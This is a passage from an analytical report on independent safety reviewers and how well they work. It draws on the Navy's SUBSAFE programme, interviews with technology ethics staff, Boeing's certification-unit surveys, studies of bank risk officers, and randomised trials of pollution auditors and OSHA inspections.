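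Naval Reactors also tries to prevent easy agreement. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and if there are none, management must itself examine the proposal critically. Contractors put their technical recommendations in formal written reports that other experts review. Between 1996 and 2003, Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's Challenger accident. The Columbia board found that NASA did not use its own accidents in this way to train new engineers and managers.

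### What the submarine record proves

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has lost one since SUBSAFE began, USS Scorpion in 1968, with 99 people aboard. NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, gives the same figures. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and the Navy has never lost a submarine that did. But Sullivan says certification would probably not have saved Scorpion, so its loss is not good evidence for or against the programme.

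The improvement is too large to be luck, since at the old rate the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines by now. But SUBSAFE was only one of the changes. The earlier period included two world wars and many diesel submarines of older design, and the number of submarines at sea has also changed. Comparing nuclear submarines with and without certification would be fairer, but the Navy has lost only two nuclear submarines, too few to separate the causes.

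The Columbia board cited Naval Reactors' record of more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. By a standard statistical rule, that record gives 95 percent confidence that the true accident rate is below about one in 1,800 reactor-years. This is good evidence of a low risk, but at that upper limit a fleet of 100 reactors could still average one accident every 18 years. The record also doesn't show which feature of the organisation prevented accidents.

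The Navy did not make its safety and quality assurance office independent until September 1985. By then SUBSAFE had gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine, so the programme's present division into three offices cannot explain that part of its record. Written requirements, evidence and audits, which date from the 1960s, are more plausible explanations.

The new office was part of the Navy's response to the best-documented lapse in the programme. In 1984 the headquarters ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE. Audits found discrepancies, and several incidents raised doubts about the quality of the work. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior specialists to investigate, and the loss of Challenger in 1986 added urgency. The reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements.

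Despite its structure, SUBSAFE had therefore started to drift much as NASA's safety system had. Unlike NASA, the Navy looked for the problem and corrected it before a certified submarine sank. Regular audits probably helped by giving reviewers a fixed standard to compare the work with. The Navy may also have been lucky that none of the defects proved fatal before then.

In another, much longer lapse, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified tests on steel for submarine hulls from 1985 to 2017. The metallurgist admitted this in federal court in 2021. Audits missed the fraud for three decades, until a colleague noticed altered records. A system that relies on signed evidence is vulnerable to forgery unless auditors sometimes repeat the tests themselves.

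Other organisations may find these programmes hard to copy. SUBSAFE deals only with flooding and leaves fire, weapons and reactors to other offices. Engineers can write precise requirements for pipes and welds. The Navy is also the only customer, so it can put its safety rules in every contract, and a builder cannot sell an uncertified submarine to anyone else. A unit that reviews airstrikes or social media features has to judge many harms, often with incomplete information and no agreed standard for an acceptable result.

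Money also matters. The Columbia board described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressures, whereas NASA's programme managers had to balance safety against cost and schedule. That protection was incomplete, since Sullivan told Congress that staff cuts could soon make it difficult to oversee submarine construction and maintenance properly. Neither Navy programme seems to have gone through cuts as deep as the shuttle's 40 percent, so it is unclear whether the same structure would survive them.

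The board's third model, the Aerospace Corporation, is a non-profit organisation that independently verifies that rockets are ready before US Air Force launches. Launches with its involvement had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Part of the gap may come from differences in the rockets or from the Air Force's willingness to spend more on each launch. But the corporation, like SUBSAFE, checks a defined product before use and has its own engineers and laboratories to do so, which NASA's safety staff lacked before both shuttle accidents.

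The contrast within the Navy is harder to attribute to general culture or national politics, because its surface and submarine forces belonged to the same service and faced the same budget caps after 2011. When surface crews in Japan fell behind on training, a waiver let them sail, but a submarine with incomplete safety records could not get its certificate until the technical authority and the safety office were satisfied. The two checks are not equivalent, since SUBSAFE certifies equipment rather than crews. Still, operational demand could gradually weaken the surface fleet's check through repeated waivers, while a submarine programme manager who wanted an exception needed approval from an office that was not responsible for the schedule.

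## What safety and ethics staff report in surveys and interviews

Accident investigators question people after a disaster, when everyone knows how the decision turned out. Researchers, regulators and companies have also interviewed or surveyed safety and ethics staff during ordinary work. The staff describe how reviewers lose influence week to week, but these accounts come only from people willing to talk.

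### Three studies of ethics staff at technology companies

Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people they call "ethics owners" for *Owning Ethics* (2019). Some were formally responsible for ethics at their company, and others had made it a personal mission. All worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California. The researchers also drew on fieldwork, including meetings of ethics owners.

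Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. All did some work on "responsible AI", which means work to make AI systems fair and accountable. Fourteen did this work alone, and 11 volunteered to do it outside their official jobs. Some of these organisations may therefore have had no harm-review unit that could decline.

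For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. Four worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics, which gave the researchers a view from outside ethics work. All three studies describe an earlier period, since even the latest appeared two years before Meta's plan to automate its product reviews became public.

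### Launch deadlines and late reviews

Few interviewees described open hostility. Product teams were mostly agreeable, according to Ali and colleagues, but product managers controlled the time and money for reviews. Senior managers set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. A former employee of a large technology company recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

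Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, shortly before release. A serious objection at that stage meant rushed work or a delay, whereas staff who joined during design could still change a product's direction. Reviewers' reputation for slowness may therefore be partly due to teams consulting them too late.

A director outside the ethics field, whom the researchers call Siva, had never consulted the company's fairness team. Siva argued, reasonably, that a small team could not keep auditing every product. Siva also said that each launch already went through a review and that ethical problems rarely surfaced. But academics had repeatedly criticised Siva's part of the company for racially biased algorithms.

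Interviewees wanted senior managers to require early reviews and let ethics staff order changes before a launch. Rakova and colleagues discussed similar ideas with 13 groups at a machine-learning conference. Several groups proposed letting individual employees, internal committees and board members each veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule them. This would give reviewers the authority to stop a system, which they lacked, but it could also let one mistaken person block a useful product. The groups did not test the idea.

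### Metrics that reward shipping

One ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that companies reward employees for revenue, launches and clicks. When ethics owners met, they nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual staff reviews. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that no available metric captured the effect of their work. Some had to describe it in terms of clicks or new users, and some thought a misleading metric was worse than none.

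The lack of a metric matters most when a safeguard would reduce a metric the company already tracks. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to find evidence for slowing some activity on the platform. To convince managers, the evidence had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, and the intern never saw evidence that strong. Columbia's engineers had faced a similar burden of proof.

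Product teams worried that fairness work would make their models less accurate, but a trust-and-safety worker told Ali and colleagues that this did not happen in practice. The worker, whom they call Dave, had once heard that getting the chief executive to adopt a top-level ethics metric would change everything.

A metric could also encourage teams to do the minimum. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, such as 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no clear answer. Metcalf and colleagues warned that checklists and software tools can give the impression that a company has finished its ethics work. They compared this with Vaughan's account of NASA, but noted that NASA at least had a clear idea of which losses were intolerable.

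### Sponsors, reorganisations and personal risk

Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they relied on persuasion. Some avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help teams build a better product. Others identified the most influential person on a team and made sure that person attended the meeting. A former engineer said sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Interviewees in the 2019 study by Rakova and colleagues similarly said managers listened to them because of their seniority or personal contacts.

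Reorganisations can destroy this kind of influence even when nobody intends to weaken ethics work. The intern at the engagement-driven company had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Technology companies reorganise often to change direction quickly, so a fast pace of work can leave a reviewer with fewer allies as well as less time. Product teams also found the reorganisations stressful.

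Outside pressure often worked better than internal argument. Rakova and colleagues found that organisations most commonly acted on responsible AI after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Some interviewees used this concern in meetings, asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out about a problem. Acting in response to outside pressure resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman described, and Ali and colleagues also concluded that companies' ethics policies were only loosely connected to practice. But they argued that the policies were not all for show, because individual staff sometimes got products changed.

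Those individuals carried much of the risk. Dave started the AI ethics work at a previous company and left because of the prospect of becoming a whistleblower with no protection. Another interviewee said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. People from marginalised backgrounds described particular pressure, and many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

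### Whether newer work agrees

Newer studies support the account of personal risk but add little on launches or metrics. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) draws on six online workshops with content moderation experts from technology companies and civil society. The author first approached industry participants through existing relationships, because they could face retaliation or lose their jobs for talking to a researcher. The workshops took place in June and July 2022, before Musk bought Twitter, so participants could not describe how the later layoffs affected the work.

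*There is literally zero funding* (2026) draws on interviews with eight people outside the platforms, all from organisations known as "trusted flaggers". Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give priority to these organisations' reports of illegal content. Every organisation on the list of trusted flaggers in October 2025 was invited to take part. The quotation in the title suggests that a checker can be independent of a platform and have a legal role but lack the money to do the job.

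The 2026 trials of Meta provide better recent evidence from inside a company. The dispute over Instagram's break reminder closely matches what earlier interviewees said about metrics, but it concerns one company and comes from lawsuits against it.

### Boeing's delegated certification unit

Unlike the technology studies, surveys at Boeing questioned one group of reviewers repeatedly. Airliners must meet safety rules set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA does not have enough staff to do all the checking (Stars and Stripes, 2021), so it lets approved companies do part of it under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Members of Boeing's unit are employed by the company, but they must represent the FAA when they approve tests and designs and issue certificates.

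In large aircraft projects, companies' own units have routinely handled more than 90 percent of the certification work for decades, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. Members of Boeing's unit have several advantages over ethics staff at technology companies: they know the aircraft well, their role has a legal basis, and they can withhold an approval that Boeing needs. But they depend on Boeing for their pay and careers.

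Many staff also do two jobs, a problem that extends beyond Boeing. An employee named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee about testing General Electric engines for the FAA while also being responsible for preparing those engines to pass.

### The surveys of 2016 to 2022

Boeing surveyed its unit in November 2016, during the certification of the 737 MAX, and more than 520 members took part. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, 39 percent believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80 percent, or roughly 160 people, had encountered it in more than one situation. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the committee's investigation, reported that 29 percent of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

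The 39 percent is harder to interpret because the survey asked about "potential undue pressure", according to Tangel and Pasztor (2019), and a cautious employee might include a situation that never affected a decision. The survey also covered staff working on a range of airliners, as Bloomberg noted, so it doesn't measure pressure on the 737 MAX alone. But respondents named causes directly related to tempo, including "High Workload causes pressure" and "Schedule Pressure". They also mentioned confusion between their work for the FAA and their work as Boeing's technical experts.

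Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later pointed out that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but a person can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. Slides published by the House Transportation Committee show that Boeing planned to define undue pressure better, revise its training and let anyone submit a concern. These steps could make pressure easier to report, but they did little about the workload and deadlines that caused it.

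More surveys followed the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA ran its own in 2021, which Levin described in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. In 2022 Boeing hired Integrity Lab, a firm that studies corporate culture.

| Survey | Run by | Replies | Pressure or interference | Fear of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Boeing | more than 520 | 39% | 29% |
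| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| May to July 2021 | FAA | – | 35% (conflicts of interest or lack of independence) | – |
| May 2022 | Integrity Lab | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

Non-response in 2022 cannot account for the whole fall from 40.1 to 13.9 percent. About 290 people did not answer that year, but even if all of them had experienced interference, the 2022 figure would have been about 39 percent. The change in questions might explain the rest, because Integrity Lab wrote new ones with the FAA's help. Respondents may also have felt safer answering an outside firm, but that should have increased the number of complaints.

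Fear of retaliation fell much less than interference did, and by 2022 it was the more common complaint. Both figures come from a summary Boeing released without the full results. Almost half of the respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem, while 5.6 percent thought it was getting worse.

### Changes to the reporting line, and the position in 2026

Before the later surveys, the FAA accused Boeing of using an "improper structure" to manage the unit from 2017 to 2019, in which some members at the South Carolina factory reported to managers the FAA had not approved for that role. Werfelman (2020) reported proposed penalties of $1.25 million for this and for undue pressure on members.

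Several changes came before the 2022 survey or around the same time:

- Boeing's engineers began reporting to the chief engineer, and the company created the post of chief aerospace safety officer, according to The Air Current.
- Boeing grouped the unit members who did the most certification work under supervisors with regulatory experience.
- A law passed in 2020 required the FAA to appoint advisers for unit members, and every member at Boeing got a named contact at the agency.
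- In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years instead of the usual five.

These changes may explain part of the improvement, but pressure may also have eased because Boeing was building fewer aircraft. The company had slowed 737 production from 52 a month to 42 in April 2019 and stopped it between January and May 2020.

An expert panel required by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still do so through pay and furlough decisions. A new supervisor therefore does not fully protect a reviewer if other managers influence the reviewer's salary. The panel also found that Boeing had no quantifiable measures of whether its safety reforms worked. The FAA announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it accepted all 53 of the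 panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing.

In January 2024, a month before that report, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing surveyed about 2,100 workers that May. Fewer than half of the frontline manufacturing staff said schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to Gulf News' *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing*. Those workers built aircraft and were not in the certification unit, so the result does not belong in the table's series. But it shows that many employees still felt pressed for time several years into the reforms.

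The FAA has since restored most of the authority it took from Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. The Transportation Department's inspector general urged the FAA to set measurable criteria before returning that power, and the Senate Commerce Committee noted in 2025 that reports of undue pressure continued. The FAA renewed the unit's overall authority for three years from June 2025. In September, citing a review of production quality, it let Boeing issue certificates in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could resume issuing the certificates.

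That decision reflects the regulator's confidence in how Boeing builds aircraft, but it doesn't show how many unit members still feel pressure or fear retaliation. Draft FAA guidance from 2022 proposed surveying such units annually, and publishing comparable results each year would help track that number.

### How far to trust these accounts

The technology studies reached a small and unusual group. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Rakova and colleagues recruited some participants through recommendations from earlier ones, which tends to bring in people with similar views. The bias could go either way, since angry staff may be more willing to talk, while those under the most pressure may be too frightened.

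The researchers' questions may also have influenced the answers. Ali and colleagues heard about many barriers to ethics work after telling participants that they wanted to hear about them. The agreement between the studies is reassuring, but their samples come from the same industry and may include some of the same companies. Reviewers can be wrong about a product, and none of the three studies checked whether the products reviewers objected to later caused harm.

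None of the studies followed the same companies through busy and quiet periods, so they can show that staff blame launch deadlines, but not how much influence staff would have had with more time. A slower schedule might change little in a company whose leaders did not care about ethics.

People who have left, including those who resign publicly from AI companies, can speak more freely, but they may also be aggrieved or want to justify leaving. Documents from the time can help check their accounts. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the company in mid-2018 to stop production temporarily because of safety concerns, then retired early in August. Pierson's emails predate the first crash, and within weeks The Seattle Times reported that unfinished work at the factory had grown to about 31,000 jobs. This evidence strongly supports Pierson's account of the pressure but does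 not prove that the pressure caused the crashes. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash.

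## Statistical studies and field experiments on independent checkers

Safety staff can describe the pressure they work under, but they can't observe how much influence they would have had under a different structure. Researchers can estimate this by comparing many organisations. Most such studies are observational, meaning that the organisations chose their own structures. If those with independent checkers do better, the study alone shows only a correlation, because the checkers may be the cause or well-run organisations may be more likely to appoint them. In a randomised experiment, a lottery decides who gets the new structure, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. If a later difference is too large to be chance, the structure probably caused it.

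The observational evidence on internal units comes from banks' risk departments. The experiments tested outside auditors and government inspectors, who are easier to assign at random.

### Chief risk officers and bank losses

A bank's risk department, part of the second of the three lines of defence, challenges the lending and trading decisions of other departments. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large listed American banking groups, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From annual reports and other filings for 1994 to 2009, they recorded six facts about each group every year:

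- whether it had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
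- whether that committee met more often than the average for the year

They combined these measures into an index with principal component analysis, which derives the weights from how the measures vary together, so the researchers don't have to choose them. The index covers the risk officer's standing and the board's oversight of risk, but not whether the officer reports to the board. Only 40 percent of the groups had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all did by 2008, so by the crisis the officer's rank and pay distinguished banks better than the title did.

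Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. They measured it as the average fall in a group's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days each year, about 12 or 13 days. The average fall was 4.7 percent.

Groups with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. An index one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) was associated with 10.6 percent lower tail risk, a smaller share of bad loans, and a return on assets higher by 89 percent of the average return. The 89 percent figure is large partly because the crisis had depressed the average. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying these estimates to normal years.

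Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index was associated with tail risk that was 5.4 percent lower when groups were compared with each other, and 13.2 percent lower when each group was compared with itself in other years. Even the larger estimate is modest, equivalent to an average fall of 4.1 percent on the worst days instead of 4.7 percent.

The index was less reliably related to the banks' holdings of the riskier mortgage-backed securities that helped set off the crisis. Groups with stronger risk departments at first seemed to hold fewer of them, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks. The study therefore doesn't establish that strong risk departments kept their banks from buying these securities.

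It also can't show which part of the index mattered. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the board's oversight, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the officer's pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight. Neither measure alone was significantly related to tail risk when they compared each group with itself over time.

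### The problem of reverse causation

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer. Its caution would then explain both, and giving a reckless bank an equally powerful risk officer might change little. The bias could also run the other way if a bank that plans to take large risks strengthens its risk department first, which would make the department look less effective than it is.

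Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of each pattern after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the worst losses that year had a lower index than other banks in the following years, and it rose no faster. If banks strengthened their controls in response to danger, the index should have risen most at these banks. This suggests that banks have fairly fixed attitudes to risk, so part of the correlation probably reflects a bank's caution rather than the work of its risk department.

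Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a change in attitude. A new chief executive might cut risky trading and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, because a bank's own change of attitude should have little influence on what its peers did. The predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk.

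This method works only if the peers' changes are related to a bank's later risk solely through its own risk department. That assumption is open to doubt because banks of similar size also tend to have similar businesses and face similar regulation. The prediction was also slightly weak in the analysis of the longer period, scoring 9.2 on a test where researchers usually want at least 10. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that strong risk departments and changing attitudes probably both matter and are very difficult to separate.

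### Reporting to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom banks' risk officers reported to. They compared 2006 data on 372 American banks with the banks' performance from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38 percent. Only the larger banks published enough detail about the reporting line, which left 85 for that part of the study.

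Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly higher share returns and return on equity than other banks. Those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive who wants growth may conflict with a risk officer who wants to limit the risks taken to achieve it.

However, only seven of the 85 risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive. With so few banks, one unusual case can change the result. If one of the seven had lost 70 percent of its value instead of 20, the group's average would have been about seven percentage points worse. Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting line before the crisis, so the crisis losses cannot have caused it, but a cautious bank may have chosen that arrangement. They found no valid way to correct for this.

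Their other results complicate the case for strong risk departments. Neither a risk officer on the executive board nor a separate risk committee was significantly related to share returns in the crisis. This doesn't directly contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, whose index also included the officer's pay and how often the committee met. A committee may make little difference if it seldom meets.

Banks with more independent directors did no better either, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth before the crisis, which encouraged risks that later turned out badly. If so, a reporting line to the board would help only if the board wanted to hear about risk.

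Conditions in banks also favour internal checkers, because a bank bears much of the loss itself when a loan or trade fails, unlike an army or a social media platform that harms outsiders.

### Injuries at firms that just meet earnings forecasts

Research on workplace injuries provides some evidence about pressure rather than structure. Managers often try hard not to miss the profit forecasts that stock analysts publish for their companies. Firms that exactly meet or barely beat a forecast are more likely than those that beat it comfortably to have taken special steps to reach it, such as postponing spending.

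In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at such firms with those at firms that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. They used data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety. The data covered relatively severe injuries, which led to time off work or professional medical attention, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

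The sample had 35,350 observations, each covering one workplace in one year, from 868 firms outside finance and regulated industries. Injury and illness rates were 5 to 15 percent higher when a firm met or just beat its forecast, according to the researchers' summary in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* puts the rates at about one worker in 24 at these firms and one in 27 at others, a difference of about 46 injuries a year for every 10,000 workers.

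The higher rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes some spending on safety. Both fit Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, in which managers try to reach a target by pressing people to work harder and cutting maintenance.

Unlike a simple comparison of profitable and struggling firms, this design helps test whether poor finances alone caused the injuries. If they had, firms that missed their forecasts should have had the highest injury rates, but they did not. Some firms that missed had probably also cut safety spending, and including them in the comparison group would make the measured effect of pressure too small.

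However, firms weren't randomly assigned to come close to their forecasts. A sudden rise in orders could overload workers and also lift profits just enough to meet a forecast, even if no manager was aiming for it. The data also don't cover the firms' safety departments, so they can't show whether a stronger department would have prevented the injuries.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at firms followed by more analysts, especially where internal governance was weak and few workers in the industry belonged to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. Close attention from analysts can discourage neglect in general, even if managers cut corners to meet a particular forecast. This study is also observational, and analysts may prefer to follow firms that are already well run.

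### The trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

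But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. The sample was the 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 in the reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

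1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits "backchecks".
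4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

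| Outcome | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported nearly three-quarters of particle readings as just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), although the true levels varied widely and 59 percent were above the limit. A reading just under the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but didn't eliminate them, as the remaining cluster of particle readings just under the limit shows.

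Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reformed system. The difference therefore came largely from their incentives rather than from more honest or skilled auditors volunteering for the reformed system.

The researchers measured actual pollution about six months after the last audits. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. The effect on air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had records of violations.

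The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. It was 57 percent under the old system and about 60 percent under the new one, a difference that chance could explain. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties when audits were accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

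Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories or auditors might have begun to collude with the people doing the backchecks.

### Randomly assigned safety inspections

While the Gujarat trial tested a better kind of checker against a worse one, research on OSHA has examined whether a visit from an outside inspector prevents injuries at all. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied California workplaces in dangerous industries, comparing 409 that the state had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not inspected.

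Injuries fell by 9.5 percent after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. Inspected firms had no detectable loss of sales or jobs and no detectable increase in closures. The US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, nevertheless rated the causal evidence as only moderate. The state had used a lottery, but the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to build their comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics.

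The same three researchers later ran a larger study without this problem, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates that entered OSHA's national lottery between 2001 and 2010. The first results appear in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. Workplaces that the lottery picked had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the next three years. Only about 80 percent of them were inspected, so the estimated effect of an inspection itself was a reduction of 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this large about 7 percent of the time, slightly more than the 5 percent that researchers usually accept.

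That estimate was probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the comparison workplaces within three years. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent roughly $4,250 to prevent each injury under the earlier estimate and $1,400 under the later one. These figures exclude what employers spent on safety.

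Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would do the most good. An overloaded harm-review unit could similarly do more with the same staff by choosing cases by expected harm rather than order of arrival. But the unit would have to choose the cases itself, because an operating team may leave out the most serious ones.

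### Which structural features have causal support

| Feature | Evidence | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the checked party chooses and pays the checker, and others recheck the work | Gujarat trial | Causal, but only for the whole package |
| Bonus for accurate reports | Second year of the Gujarat trial | Suggestive timing |
| Visits from a government safety inspector | OSHA lottery | Causal |
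| Senior, well-paid risk officer and active risk committee | 72 banking groups | Correlation |
| Risk officer who reports to the board | 7 of 85 banks | Correlation, few cases |

The lottery in Gujarat assigned all the reforms together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The bonus began only in the second year, and auditors at reformed plants reported sharply higher pollution as soon as it started. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. Backchecks may also have helped, since auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately after a recent backcheck.

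Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay, backchecks and random assignment of auditors depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher pay and still skip the measurements. Backchecks would be less effective if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would continue to attract customers. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to cover real measurements.

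This matters for laws that copy only one part. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, each platform chooses and pays the auditor for its yearly audit, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The same question arises with audit duties for AI developers.

The trial also shows that legal protection was not enough to keep audits honest. Plants in both groups were legally required to undergo an audit, and auditors in both groups could lose their licences for lying, yet false reporting was widespread under the old system. A legal basis may still be necessary, since few factories would pay for an audit voluntarily. None of these studies tested stop authority.

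### Why the results may not apply to internal units

Auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could close factories, and the dirtiest factories cleaned up because they expected penalties. An internal unit usually reports to the same leaders who set the pace of operations, and those leaders can read an accurate warning and do nothing. Without a similar threat of penalties, more honest internal reports might not reduce harm at all.

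Pollution is also unusually easy to recheck. A second team can sample the same pipe ten days later, using the same method, and compare the result with a numerical limit. Airstrikes and social media features have no agreed numerical limit, so competent reviewers may disagree about them. A bonus for agreeing with a second reviewer could then reward conventional opinions instead of accuracy.

However, a second team can recheck some internal work. For example, it could examine a sample of the military's decisions to reject reports of civilian casualties and look for missed evidence. Azmat Khan's investigation did something similar from outside the military and found serious errors. Rechecking seems most promising for factual findings like these and least promising for predictions about an unfamiliar product.

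Random assignment requires several interchangeable checkers, but many internal units have only a few specialists, who need months to learn how an operation works. Duflo and colleagues note a similar problem in financial auditing, where auditors need time to learn a client's accounts, and suggest longer assignments there. An internal unit could rotate its reviewers every few years, or let a central office assign them so that an operating manager cannot pick a lenient one.

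Independence might also reduce what an internal reviewer learns. An environmental auditor can measure a pipe whether or not the factory's staff are friendly, but a product reviewer often learns of a problem because an engineer mentions it. If engineers come to see the reviewer as an inspector, they may say less, as engineers did at the firms where they hid defects from compliance managers.

The effect could instead be larger inside an organisation. An outside auditor who loses one client still has others, but an internal reviewer depends on one employer for salary and promotion, so removing that dependence might change the reviewer's behaviour more than it changed the auditors'. Boeing's certification staff are a plausible example, because they feared retaliation even when they knew how to report pressure.

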